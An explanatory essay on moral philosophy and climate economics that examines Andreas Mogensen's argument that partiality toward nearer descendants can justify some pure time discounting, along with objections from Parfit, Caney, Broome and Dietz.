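# Can partiality toward our nearer descendants justify discounting the future? Andreas Mogensen's argument

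## What is pure time preference, and why do most philosophers reject it?

Pure time preference is the practice of giving a person's welfare less weight because it comes later, regardless of whether that person will be richer than we are or might never exist. Economists often build it into their assessments of long-term policy, and most moral philosophers think they are wrong to. In *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* (2022), the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen asks whether the familiar moral idea that people may, and perhaps must, care more about those close to them than about strangers could justify it. Our ties to later generations weaken as we go from our children to our grandchildren and beyond. Mogensen argues that this does justify some discounting of later people's welfare, though within limits that still leave the far future a great deal of weight.

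### The Ramsey formula

A sea wall or a carbon tax costs people something now and benefits other people later. To decide whether such a project is worth it, economists use a social discount rate: the lowest riskless return the project must earn before a society does well to give up present consumption for it. (Consumption here takes in leisure, health and a decent environment as well as the things people buy.) In 1928 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, worked out what that rate depends on:

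r = δ + ηg

Here r is the social discount rate, δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η (eta) is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer.

To see where the two terms come from, start with the total that economists try to maximise. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, writes it as

V = ∫ Δ(t) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt

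where N(t) is the number of people alive at time t, c(t) is what each of them consumes, and u converts that consumption into well-being. Δ(t) is the utility discount factor, the weight on well-being at that date, with the weight today set at 1. (Everyone alive at the same moment consumes the same amount in this model, a simplification that Greaves calls far from innocuous.)

Suppose Δ(t) falls at a steady rate δ, so that Δ(t) = e^(−δt). One more unit of consumption at time t then adds e^(−δt) · u′(c(t)) to the total, where u′ is the well-being a person gets from a little extra consumption. The weight e^(−δt) falls at the rate δ however much people consume. The u′ term also falls as people get richer, because a tenth coat benefits its owner less than a first. If each 1% of growth in consumption reduces u′ by η%, then u′ falls at the rate ηg. The value of the extra unit therefore falls at the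 combined rate r = δ + ηg.

If η is 1.5 and growth is 2% a year, then with δ at zero, r is 3%, and a benefit worth $1 million a century from now is worth about $52,000 today. With δ at 1.5%, r is 4.5%, and the same benefit is worth about $12,000 today. The higher δ removes more than three-quarters of the value, even though nothing about the future people or their circumstances has changed.

The ηg term reflects differences in wealth. A dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one even when both are alive today, and if our descendants turn out poorer than we are, g is negative and the term gives their consumption more weight. Risk is a separate reason to discount, because a future benefit may never arrive or nobody may be around to receive it. Someone can discount for both growth and risk and still hold that each person's welfare counts equally whenever they live. Philosophers object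 to the discounting that remains after growth and risk are accounted for.

### Nordhaus, Stern and expert opinion since

The disagreement became famous through climate policy. In his 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern called for deep and early cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built the DICE model of the climate and the economy, favoured a slower start. In the working-paper version of *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿?*, Mogensen attributes this difference mainly to discounting. Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% a year and Stern at 0.1%.

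Stern's 0.1% allows only for the chance, each year, that some outside event wipes humanity out, so his rate of pure time preference in the strict sense was zero. The 0.1% implies a roughly 10% chance of extinction over a century, which Stern thought rather large. To illustrate the effect of a positive rate, he pointed out that at 2% a year the welfare of someone born in 1995 gets about half the weight of the welfare of someone born in 1960.

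Nordhaus inferred his figure from market returns, not from an argument that people born later matter less. He took the return that investors actually earn, made assumptions about η and g, and solved the formula for δ. Stern replied that people trading in markets are mostly making private choices over a few decades, which can't settle what a society owes to people who are not yet there to trade. Contributors to Regulation (2025), a policy magazine, still accuse researchers of dodging the ethics by passing off the choice of discount rate as a scientific finding. Whatever the merits of market rates for other purposes, inferring δ from them provides no moral reason for it, and anyone who wants to defend a positive δ as *right* still has to find one.

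Many economists also favor a δ of zero or close to it. Ramsey did, as did Arthur Pigou, Roy Harrod, Robert Solow and Amartya Sen. In 2014 Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed economists who had published on discounting. The economists most often recommended a δ of zero, with a median of 0.5% and a mean of 1.1%, according to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018). The same team later put the same questions to philosophers, whose median recommendation was 0.075%, according to *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023).

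That second number needs some care. The team found only 46 philosophers with relevant expertise, 29 of them replied (in 2016 and 2017), and just 14 were willing to name a value for δ. Many disliked the whole framework. Still, the difference from the economists was statistically significant, and its direction is no surprise. Compounding each rate annually gives the following weights, with welfare today at 1:

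| δ per year | Source of the figure | Weight on welfare in 100 years | Weight on welfare in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Nordhaus | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 0.5% | Median economist | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.1% | Stern (extinction risk only) | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.075% | Median philosopher | 0.93 | 0.86 |

But a lower δ does not necessarily mean a lower discount rate. When Nesje and colleagues ran the two medians through an updated version of DICE, the recommended climate policies were almost identical. The social cost of carbon (the damage, in money, from one more ton of carbon dioxide) was $219 on the philosophers' values and $227 on the economists'. The philosophers had a higher median η, 1.25 against 1, and a higher η raises the discount rate when consumption is growing. If η is held fixed, δ matters a lot. In a regression in *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* (2025), each extra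 percentage point of δ is associated with a social cost of carbon that is $112 lower per ton of carbon, or about $31 lower per ton of carbon dioxide. The choice of δ still matters to governments, since the United States and others have used DICE to calculate the social cost of carbon. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) presents the 2023 version of DICE, which has a new treatment of risk.

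One philosopher in the survey defended almost exactly the position that Mogensen explores, using the Confucian idea of "differentiated love" to argue for a positive δ that falls to zero within a few generations.

### Caney's argument and Mogensen's reply

Mogensen points out that a person needn't be a utilitarian to be impartial between generations, though Nordhaus attributed Stern's impartiality to the British utilitarian tradition. John Rawls, probably the leading critic of utilitarianism in the last century, wrote that there are "no grounds for discounting future well-being" out of pure time preference. Simon Caney, a political philosopher who also rejects utilitarianism, has given what Mogensen treats as the basic moral argument for that conclusion.

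Caney argues that the date at which people live is the wrong kind of fact to affect what they are entitled to. Being born in 2150 rather than 1990 doesn't make anyone less deserving, or make their hunger or illness less pressing. It is therefore hard to see how a date could lower anyone's moral status, so Caney concludes that we should not give a later person's welfare less weight.

Mogensen accepts the claim about moral status but denies that the conclusion follows. He says he cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think that she has a higher moral status or that everyone else ought to value her well-being above other people's. His reason for favouring her is that he is married to her. Similarly, people could be justified in caring more about those nearer in time without thinking that people who live later have a lower moral status.

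Philosophers such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit distinguish agent-neutral from agent-relative reasons. An agent-neutral reason applies to everyone, whatever their relation to the people affected. A stranger's agony, for example, gives anybody a reason to help. An agent-relative reason depends on the agent's relation to someone, as a parent's reason to favour their own child does. Caney considers whether later people are less deserving or less needy, which would give everyone an agent-neutral reason to discount their welfare, and he finds no such reason. His conclusion also requires the premise that no other kind of reason could justify discounting, which Mogensen rejects.

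This reply seems right but limited. Caney claimed that place in time does not matter *in itself*, and he could accept everything about Mogensen's marriage example without giving up that claim. If family ties justify the discount, then the ties are what matter morally, and the date is only a rough guide to them. The example also doesn't show that our relation to people living in 2150 is anything like our relation to a spouse or a child. The reply does establish that equal moral status cannot settle the question alone. Someone who thinks δ must be zero has to look at our actual relationships with later generations and explain why those relationships give us no reason to favour the nearer ones.

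### Can a welfare function be partial?

A more technical worry is that economists derive the Ramsey formula from a social welfare function, the total V above, that looks impartial by construction, since it adds up everybody's well-being from no particular standpoint. Greaves gives the natural reading of this function, as a measure of overall good. On this reading, a parent may have excellent reasons to favour a child, but those reasons have no place in the function because they don't make the child's life worth more than a classmate's. Ethics is usually divided into a theory of what people *ought to do* and a theory of which outcomes are better, and permission to put one's nearest and dearest first belongs to the former.

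Mogensen's answer draws on Kelleher (2017), who argues in *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics* that philosophers have attributed to economists a commitment they need not accept. Ramsey was working with a utilitarian theory, and later economists kept his mathematics without necessarily keeping his ethics. The algebra allows V to represent either goodness from an impartial point of view or the priorities that a particular group of people has reason to hold. Some economists already use it in the second way. Mogensen cites Partha Dasgupta, who thinks that in judging climate policy we should take into account our own possible responsibility for inequality between generations. Although who caused an inequality doesn't affect how unequal the outcome is, it does affect what the people who caused it ought to do about it.

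So the objection fails as a claim about what welfare functions must mean. But if V includes our partiality toward our own descendants, then the policy that maximises V is the one *we* have most reason to choose, and an economist who calls it "optimal" can't also mean that it produces the best outcome impartially considered. People alive in 2200 might use a different function and rank the same policies differently, and neither group would be mistaken. Kelleher concludes only that pure time preference might be defensible in certain circumstances, and he closes with a further argument that he thinks would, if sound, be decisive against it as economists now tend to use it.

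### Where the title comes from

Economists had discussed the idea that partiality might support a positive δ well before Mogensen took it up. Mogensen (2019), in *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?*, a talk at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, suggests that Kenneth Arrow may have been the first to raise it. Mogensen also credits an article by Thomas Schelling, but both contributions date from the mid-1990s, so it is hard to be sure which came first. (Arrow's better-known argument for a positive δ is a different one, about how much a zero rate would oblige people to save.) Beckerman and Hepburn raised the idea again in the debate over Stern's review, in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*.

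Looking back on the controversy in 2008, Stern cited Beckerman and Hepburn along with a paper of his own, Dietz, Hepburn and Stern (2008), in *Economics, ethics and climate change*, and wrote that he had heard "only one ethical argument for positive δ" with "some traction". The argument was that we feel more for those close to us, such as family or clan, than for those further off. He didn't accept it. He noted that people often explain such feelings by their usefulness to the survival of groups, and he saw little relevance in that when the survival of the whole planet is at issue.

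Mogensen's title is therefore a quotation from Stern, with "only one" changed to "the only" and a question mark added. Mogensen does not set out to prove that no other argument exists, though the title could easily be read as saying so. In his June 2019 talk, he said he had come neither to praise this kind of discounting nor to bury it. In the working paper that October, he went further and said outright that pure time preference is justifiable on these grounds. A revised version appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2022, with the subtitle "Partiality and pure time preference".

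Philosophers had given the idea much less attention than economists had. The only sustained critical discussion by a philosopher that Mogensen could find takes up slightly less than a page in an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), published a decade before Arrow and Schelling wrote. Parfit argues there that family ties cannot support the kind of discount rate economists normally apply.

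## How would family ties justify discounting, and do Parfit's objections defeat it?

Parfit grants that people may care more about their children than about their grandchildren, and that this might justify some kind of discount rate. He denies that it could justify the kind economists use, which reduces the weight on welfare by the same percentage every year and applies to all costs and benefits. Mogensen calls discounting based on family ties "discounting for kinship", and argues in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿?* that Parfit's objections do not defeat it.

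### The argument from kinship

The argument goes like this:

1. The people of the next generation are our children. (For those who have none, they may be nephews and nieces.)
2. By common-sense morality, each of us may give our children's interests much more weight than strangers' interests, and perhaps we must.
3. The same holds for grandchildren, grandnephews and grandnieces, but to a lesser degree, because the tie is weaker.
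4. The tie goes on weakening with each generation, and the partiality it justifies weakens too.
5. We may therefore give each generation's welfare less weight than the welfare of the generation before it.

Steps 2 and 3 describe attitudes most people have, and step 4 extrapolates from them to descendants about whom hardly anyone has a settled attitude.

Mogensen uses "kinship" in the anthropologists' broad sense, for whatever relationship between family members gives them reason to favour one another. It need not involve shared genes, so an adopted daughter counts if adoption creates such a relationship. Philosophers disagree about how much biology matters to family obligations, and Mogensen thinks he can stay out of that dispute. Perhaps he can, but the answer affects the rate of discounting. Genetic relatedness halves with each generation, while a tie that consists in raising and knowing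 someone ends with the last descendants we live to meet.

The date is a fairly reliable proxy for kinship, since later descendants are nearly always more distant relatives. Mogensen therefore treats a positive δ as a heuristic.

Whether discounting for kinship is *pure* time preference depends on the definition. In the Ramsey formula, δ covers any discounting that remains after growth and risk, so it would include discounting for kinship. But if pure time preference means caring less about people *because* they live later, discounting for kinship doesn't qualify. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, thinks that nearness in time matters in itself, and counts Mogensen among the philosophers who use time as a proxy for something else.

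Greene (2024), in *Social bias, not time bias*, thinks the debate has wrongly focused on time instead of social distance. In one example, Cleopatra can have an extra dessert, but a stranger will die many centuries later as a result. Greene doubts that she would care whether the stranger lived in 1522 or 2022, though she might well care whether the victim was a queen or a commoner. If people who discount later generations are responding to social distance, economists should at least rename the discounting parameter an "estimate of social preference", and eventually measure social distance directly. This view fits Mogensen's argument, but it also shows that the argument gives little support to time preference as such, since two people living in 2150 are equally distant in time even if only one is your descendant.

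### Grave harms

Parfit thinks that discounting for kinship should not extend to grave harms. He imagines that the US government plans to resume atmospheric nuclear tests and expects the fallout to kill several people. The government may generally put its own citizens first, but Parfit asks whether it may therefore move the tests to the Indian Ocean, so that the fallout kills foreigners instead. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, which contains an early version of the argument, he finds it plausible that special relations make no moral difference in such a case, and suggests that we may think the same about harms to our remote successors. He asserts both points more firmly in *Reasons and Persons*. If he is right, we could discount the benefits we leave to later generations but not the deaths we cause among them, so kinship could not justify discounting in much of climate policy.

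Mogensen first replies with the Non-Identity Problem, which Parfit made famous. Who comes to exist depends on when people conceive. A large climate or energy policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so a few centuries later there may be nobody alive who would have existed under a different policy. A woman in 2300 might have a life that is hard because of our emissions but still worth living. If we had cut emissions, she would never have existed, so our emissions haven't made her worse off. On some accounts of harm, it follows that we haven't harmed her. A rule against discounting the harms we inflict would then apply to little in the far future. Mogensen adds that her suffering still matters, and questions only whether "inflicting harm" is a useful category for such cases.

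This is the weaker of his two replies. It depends on a disputed account of harm. Many people would say that a company whose buried waste poisons someone in 2300 has harmed her, even if the company's actions helped bring about her existence. The reply also doesn't help with the next few decades, when many of the people affected will be alive whatever we choose.

Mogensen puts more weight on a trolley case. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Many people think you may divert it. But if the person on the side track is your own child, your reasons against diverting it become much stronger, and the philosopher Frances Kamm thinks it would be wrong. In his 2019 talk, Mogensen also cited Dante, who puts people who kill their parents, siblings or children in the frozen lake at the bottom of Hell. Lloyd similarly says that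 most people would want more lives saved before they accepted the sacrifice of a friend than of a stranger.

This refutes the claim that special relations make *no* difference to the infliction of harm, but it doesn't undermine Parfit's nuclear example. In the trolley case, you have an extra reason not to kill your child, but that doesn't give you any extra licence to kill a stranger. If your child were alone on the main track and a stranger alone on the side track, it would be much less clear that you may turn the trolley. Moving the tests to the Indian Ocean resembles this second case, as does burning coal to spare ourselves a cost when the deaths will come centuries later.

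A single discount factor can't capture the difference between causing a death and failing to prevent one, because it lowers the weight on a distant death equally in both cases. So Parfit overstated his objection, but a narrower version still looks sound to anyone who thinks that causing a death is worse. On this version, family ties may not entitle us to benefit our own generation by causing the deaths of later people, even where they entitle us to help our own generation first. Mogensen compares Parfit's claim to what Caney calls the Scope Restricted View, on which we may discount some costs and benefits for time but never violations of human rights.

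### The stranger constraint

Parfit also objects that discounting for kinship has to level off. According to common-sense morality, we should give some weight to everyone's interests, and family ties add what Mogensen calls a "top up" to that basic concern. Only the top-up fades down the generations. Once it is gone, we still owe a remote descendant as much concern as we owe an unrelated person alive today. A descendant must therefore never count for less than a stranger alive now, a limit we can call the stranger constraint.

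Any constant positive δ eventually breaks the constraint, because the weight on our descendants keeps shrinking toward zero while the concern we owe a stranger stays the same. Parfit writes that perhaps our children should concern us more than our grandchildren, but he asks whether the fifteenth generation should concern us more than the sixteenth. Lloyd points out that a constant rate implies some date so distant that saving one person today takes priority over saving a billion people then, and finds it extremely implausible that any date is that distant.

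Mogensen states the constraint in words, but it is easy to put into a formula. Give a stranger alive now a weight of 1, and suppose that one of us counts K times as much. Our top-up is then K − 1. Let a(t) be the fraction of the top-up that remains for descendants living t years from now, so that a(t) starts at 1 and falls toward 0. Those descendants get a weight of 1 + (K − 1)a(t). Dividing by K, to set the weight on our own welfare at 1, gives the utility discount factor:

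D(t) = [1 + (K − 1)a(t)] / K

As a(t) approaches 0, D(t) approaches 1/K and never drops below it. So δ must approach zero.

The constraint lets us judge how much weight to give future welfare by asking how far we may favour our own family over strangers. Most people have some idea about that, but few have any idea how much weight to give someone living 500 years from now. Mogensen applies this to the 1.5% rate that Nordhaus used, which gives welfare 500 years from now a weight of about 1/1,710. We could accept that only if we also valued a gain to one of us more than the same gain to 1,710 strangers alive today, which Mogensen thinks would require "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". Leaving extinction risk aside, he suggests that the weight should never drop below 1/500.

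Mogensen doesn't derive the 500, and it fits awkwardly with another of his examples. Suppose a parent buys their child an expensive present when a cheap one would have made the child reasonably happy, and the difference could have helped children in extreme poverty. Common sense permits this, and Mogensen takes it to permit weighting one's own child's welfare at "hundreds or thousands times" a stranger's. If a weight in the thousands is acceptable, it is hard to call 1,710 excessive. But he thinks morality *requires* much less partiality than it permits, and he sets aside Peter Singer's doubts about whether we may buy such luxuries at all. So a defensible floor could be lower than 1/500 or much higher.

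The formula also helps explain why Mogensen sets aside other ties. People who have been through the same thing, such as soldiers from the same war, often feel solidarity without having met. People who share a historical moment may have a similar bond, and Mogensen's examples for his own contemporaries include the Great Recession and Brexit. He grants that the idea has some plausibility but thinks the bond is far too weak to matter for policy. If sharing a moment made our contemporaries count 20% more than other people, K would be 1.2, and no one's weight could fall below about 0.83. Mogensen conjectures that every tie except kinship is similarly weak. He doesn't argue for this case by case, but common-sense morality does treat family ties as unusually weighty.

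To illustrate the timing, suppose that K is 500 and that the top-up halves every 30 years, roughly as genetic relatedness would. These numbers are not Mogensen's.

| Years from now | Weight at a constant 1.5% | Weight under kinship discounting | Kinship δ at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/4 | 1/10 | 2.3% |
| 200 | 1/20 | 1/85 | 1.9% |
| 300 | 1/87 | 1/336 | 0.8% |
| 500 | 1/1,710 | 1/498 | 0.01% |
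| 1,000 | about 1/3,000,000 | 1/500 | almost 0 |

On these assumptions, kinship discounting discounts more heavily than Nordhaus's rate for about the first four centuries. The floor protects people in the far future but does little for people living in 2200.

### Plans that later generations would reverse

A falling δ creates a new problem. Economists usually want social preferences to be dynamically consistent, meaning that if we prefer a plan now, we should still prefer it later unless we have learned something new. A constant rate meets this requirement. At 1.5%, a unit of welfare is worth about 1.56 times as much as a unit 30 years later, whether the 30 years begin today or in year 300.

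Kinship discounting, by contrast, can lead later generations to reverse our preferences. Using the numbers from the table, suppose we can provide either 1 unit of welfare in year 300 or 1.5 units in year 330. For us, D(300)/D(330) is only about 1.20, so we prefer the larger, later benefit. People living in year 300 will give their own welfare full weight and the welfare of people 30 years later about half, a ratio of about 2.0, so they will prefer the 1 unit. If every generation discounts in the same way, the switch will come much sooner, about 60 years from now.

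The philosopher John Broome has repeatedly criticised time discounting on these grounds. Mogensen quotes him: "This sort of incoherence in policymaking is not consistent with rational agency." Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, gives an example of how such incoherence can harm a single person. Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, when she doesn't much mind which day a benefit comes on, she gives up 20 of Wednesday's units for 30 more on Thursday. By Tuesday she cares far more about Wednesday, and she gives up 40 of Thursday's units for 10 more on Wednesday. Her own free choices leave her with 50 units on each day, 10 fewer than she started with.

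Mogensen replies that inconsistency is a fault only within a suitably unified outlook. Two people with opposite beliefs haven't jointly made a mistake in reasoning. Successive generations are different people with different children to favour, so we have no reason to expect their priorities to match. He adds that Parfit's own views about personal identity allow even one person's rational preferences to shift in this way, and he cites Ahmed in support. But Ahmed considers such preferences irrational because they can be exploited, so the citation is more useful against Parfit than against Broome.

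A case from Lloyd helps Mogensen more because it involves only one person. A morally perfect man inherits money and decides to set up a charitable foundation. His wife is an archaeologist who has devoted her life to ancient Mesopotamia, so he plans to fund a museum of her discoveries. A reliable oracle then tells him that she will die in several decades and that he will marry a cancer researcher. He must choose between a flexible charter and one that commits the foundation to the museum forever. He knows that he will later have strong reason to spend the money on cancer research, and that he will be right to do so. Yet his obligation to his present wife gives him some reason to choose the inflexible charter now. His obligations change because his relationships change, and it is hard to see anything irrational in that.

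The case seems to answer Broome's charge, since even a perfectly rational person's priorities can shift in this way. But Alice still suffers a loss, and generations can suffer the same kind. On the numbers above, we would give up 1 unit of welfare in year 300 to create 1.3 units in year 330. People in year 300 would then give up those 1.3 units to get 0.7 units for themselves. Year 330 would be back where it started and year 300 would be 0.3 units worse off, so nobody would have gained, even though no generation reasoned badly.

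A government that discounts for kinship therefore can't simply choose the plan with the highest total, because later governments may not carry it out. A fund for people in year 330 is worth paying into only if everyone in between leaves it alone. We could look for policies that are hard to undo, like the inflexible charter, but they would bind other people, who have promised us nothing and are as entitled to favour their own children as we are to favour ours. Lloyd's man would be binding himself, and he could do it just by making his wife a promise, which would give him a reason to keep funding the museum after he remarried. Mogensen doesn't say whether we should bind later generations, defer to them or plan around what they are likely to do, but his point that the generations are not a single agent makes binding them harder to justify.

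## Can humanity as a whole be partial to its nearer descendants?

Public policy affects other people's descendants as well as our own. A Dutch woman may care more about her children than about her great-great-grandchildren, but that gives her no reason to care more about a Bangladeshi child alive today than about one born in 2150, because she isn't related to either. If she gives a stranger 1/K of the weight she gives herself, both children get that same weight, regardless of when they are born.

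Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿?*, applies the point to climate policy. Climate change will mostly harm developing countries, but developed countries have the strongest duty to prevent that harm. The Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg asked whether rich countries should cut emissions to help poor people later or pay for development to help poor people now. He calculated that the cost of complying with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would have paid for basic health care, education, water and sanitation for everyone in the developing world. Such a choice depends heavily on the value of δ, and for most people in rich countries, kinship supports a δ of zero.

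Kinship also doesn't supply the single discount rate, δ, that economists' models apply to everybody. Each person has different relatives to favour, so it makes little sense to ask how steeply to discount the future without specifying whose reasons and which future people we mean.

### The drowning case

Mogensen answers that the reasons belong collectively to everyone now alive, a view he calls "global collectivism". He finds this standpoint already in the climate debate. Stern described his subject as "social decisions by the world community now". Nordhaus teased him for adopting "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner", but the welfare function in Nordhaus's own DICE model also represents the preferences of the world as a whole, and he uses the model to recommend a single carbon price for every country.

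Mogensen uses a rescue case to explain how a group could be partial. Hiroko's son Kasei and Nadezhda's daughter Nikki are drowning, and so is Zoya, a stranger to all of them. Neither mother can save anyone alone, but together they can save exactly two of the three. Intuitively, they should save Kasei and Nikki. Yet Nadezhda individually has no reason to prefer saving that pair to saving Nikki and Zoya, since Kasei and Zoya are both strangers to her. Hiroko likewise has no reason to prefer it to saving Kasei and Zoya. Mogensen concludes that the two women together have a reason of partiality that neither has alone.

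Mogensen thinks that "the world community now" may have reasons of the same kind when it acts together. The next generation are our children, so together we have special reason to care about them. Later generations are more distant relatives, so we have less reason to favour them.

The intuition about the case seems right, but it has a more modest explanation. Hiroko is equally content with either pair that includes Kasei, and Nadezhda with either pair that includes Nikki. Kasei and Nikki are the only pair that both women rank top. Two mothers who respected each other's reasons would therefore choose that pair, even if they had no partial reasons as a group. On this explanation, a group favours someone only where its members' own preferences fit together in this way.

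If global collectivism is correct, both limits disappear. There can be one δ, because a single group is discounting each later generation as a whole. No future person is unrelated to that group, since everyone yet to be born will descend from somebody alive now. The Dutch woman has no tie to a Bangladeshi born in 2150, but some people in Bangladesh today have one, and they belong to the group. The abstract of the 2022 version of *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿?* keeps the 2019 claim that the limitations "largely fall away" in decisions that concern the whole global community, and adds climate change as an example.

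Rich countries that accept this solution must also give the welfare of today's poor full weight instead of 1/K, because on this view nobody is a stranger to the world community. A rich country can't adopt the world's standpoint to discount the welfare of Bangladeshis in 2150 and then return to its own standpoint to discount the welfare of Bangladeshis now.

The solution also applies only to some decisions. Mogensen proposes global collectivism for problems that require countries to act together, such as climate change, dangerous biotechnologies and risks from artificial intelligence. If a Dutch ministry decides alone whether to pay for sea walls or clinics in Bangladesh, it is acting for the Netherlands, and kinship still seems to support a δ of zero for that decision.

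### Strangers on another planet

Global collectivism might also seem to remove the stranger constraint. If everyone alive belongs to the group, there is no unrelated person alive now whose weight could set a minimum for our descendants, so even steep discounting would be allowed.

Mogensen rejects this conclusion and credits the objection to Alexander Dietz, a philosopher (not the economist who wrote with Stern). There could have been human beings outside the world community, living on another planet, for example. It is morally arbitrary that there are none, so their absence shouldn't affect how much weight we owe to people in 2500. We should therefore ask how far we could favour ourselves over such strangers if they existed, and never give our descendants less weight than we would give those strangers.

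This seems right. Otherwise, if astronomers found a lost human colony tonight, we would owe more to people in 2500, even though nothing about them or our tie to them had changed.

The constraint is harder to apply to humanity as a whole, though. Most people have some idea how far a parent may favour a child, but hardly anyone has a view about how far eight billion people may together favour themselves over human beings elsewhere. Mogensen arrived at his figure of 1/500 by thinking about loyalty to a family or clan, and he doesn't show that humanity as a whole is entitled to that much partiality. If it is entitled to less, the floor should be higher and the discounting milder.

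### Who has these reasons?

Mogensen leaves several questions about global collectivism open, starting with who belongs to the world community. Its members could be all living human beings, all states, or the parties to the United Nations climate convention. Living human beings have children, but they have no shared procedure for making decisions, so it is hard to see how they could be a collective agent. The parties to the convention have something closer to a procedure in their annual conference, but they are states, which don't have children, so it isn't clear that they have the family ties.

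Perhaps the group needn't be an agent. The students in a class can be twelve in number although no single student is, and Mogensen suggests that a reason might belong to people together in the same way. Dietz (2016), in *What We Together Ought to Do*, offers some support for this. In one example, two industrialists each hold a supply of a chemical. If both release it, they will reverse global warming. If neither does, warming will kill millions, and if only one does, the result will be far worse than warming. Each is determined not to release it, whatever the other does. Each is therefore making the best available choice given what the other will do, yet something is plainly wrong with what they are doing. Dietz explains this by saying that they *together* ought to release the chemical.

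If he is right, a group can have decisive reason to do something that no member ought to do alone. But the industrialists' reason is to save lives, and anyone can have that kind of reason. Dietz is more cautious about love, friendship and family relationships, which he thinks may give individuals reasons that groups could not have.

Mogensen concedes that a parent's reasons can't simply pass to a group. If Hiroko and John are Kasei's parents, each has a reason to care especially about him, but no group they belong to is one of his parents. Dietz also doubts that individuals' reasons generally pass to their groups. You may have strong reason to make sure you keep your promises, but it isn't clear that every group you belong to has an equally strong reason to make sure you do. He thinks reasons are especially unlikely to pass to groups whose members have no prior relationship with one another,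 as is true of most of humanity.

In another of Dietz's examples, you and a colleague are about to save two strangers when you learn that your own child is in danger elsewhere, and there isn't time for both rescues. *Collective Reasons and Agent-Relativity* (Dietz 2021) argues that the two of you as a group ought to save the strangers, while you ought to leave and save your child. Here the parent's tie gives the group no special reason to save the child, whereas in Mogensen's drowning case it seems to. The modest explanation fits both verdicts. Hiroko and Nadezhda can each have what they most want without the other giving up anything, but your colleague has every reason to prefer saving two strangers to saving your one child.

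Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* (2025), doubts that whole generations can be related to one another and questions whether kinship matters morally. He explains why the argument still needs whole generations. For an individual, distance in time may be a poor guide to kinship over very long periods. It isn't clear that you are less closely related to a random person living ten thousand years from now than to a random person alive today, because families mix over time and the future person may well be your descendant. Mogensen can say that everyone in the far future descends from *us*, but this requires the relation between generations that Riedener doubts.

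Riedener also doubts that the collective standpoint matters enough to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Single governments, individual donors and people choosing careers make many of the choices that interest longtermists. Global collectivism could guide these choices only if the group's reasons also gave its members reasons.

Dietz thinks a group's reasons sometimes give its members reasons. On his account, if we together have a reason to do something, you have a reason to do your part, but only if the others will do theirs. He argues that a group's general reasons to do good need never change what you ought to do, because you already have those reasons yourself and counting them twice would be a mistake. But reasons that depend on the group's own special relationships could give Nadezhda a reason to prefer Kasei to Zoya that she lacks on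 her own. Magnus Jedenheim replies that Dietz's account of when members inherit a group's reasons has counterintuitive implications too.

Even if Dietz is right, other reasons can outweigh your reason to do your part. In one version of his rescue case, the joint mission would save your colleague's two children while your own child is in danger elsewhere. The group has more reason to save the two, even if parents' reasons also become reasons for the group, but it is still plausible that you should leave and save your own child. Similarly, a climate plan could be best for the next generation as a whole but bad for the children of a particular mining town, whose parents might then have most reason to oppose it.

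### Do the ties still weaken when we add them up?

Mogensen doesn't explain how the ties of eight billion people combine into a single tie between generations. The obvious method is to add them. The following test, which he doesn't run, raises a problem for his argument if the strength of a tie depends on genetic relatedness.

A child is related to each of two parents by 1/2, a grandchild to each of four grandparents by 1/4, and a great-grandchild to each of eight great-grandparents by 1/8. With each further generation, the ties are half as strong but there are twice as many, so total relatedness is always 1. Apart from new mutations, people in 2500 will inherit all their genes from people alive today, just as our own children do. If the group's partiality follows total relatedness, it has no reason to favour the nearer generation.

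Total relatedness still doesn't fall from one generation to the next if we count aunts, uncles and cousins, because a child's relatedness to anyone in an older generation is the average of its two parents' relatedness to that person. The total also doesn't fall when family lines merge, because relatedness is summed over every line of descent.

The group's tie therefore weakens only if individual ties fade by more than half each generation. In the table below, the group's total tie to a child is set at 1, and children are the first generation.

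| Strength of each tie relative to the generation before | Total tie to a child | To a grandchild | To a great-grandchild | To someone in the fifth generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.44 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 (genetic relatedness) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

If grandparents care about each grandchild 60% as much as about each child, which doesn't seem unusual, the group's tie to its descendants grows stronger with each generation. If they care 40% as much, the tie weakens by a fifth each generation, or about 0.7% a year if generations are 30 years apart.

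Eden (2024), in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, reaches a similar result with an economic model. Suppose parents care about their children's welfare half as much as their own, and we add up what every generation cares about, with no discounting. Your welfare counts 1.5 times, once because you care about it and half because your parents do. Your children's welfare also counts 1.5 times, once because they care about it and half because you do, so parental love gives neither generation an advantage. Eden proves this for constant population growth, and calculates that parental love makes a negligible difference when growth varies as it has in practice.

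Eden's total includes the wishes of the dead, whereas Mogensen's world community contains only people alive now. Dropping past generations from Eden's total doesn't justify the discount. In the simplest example, it makes the children's welfare count more than the parents', because the parents' weight falls to 1 while the children's stays at 1.5.

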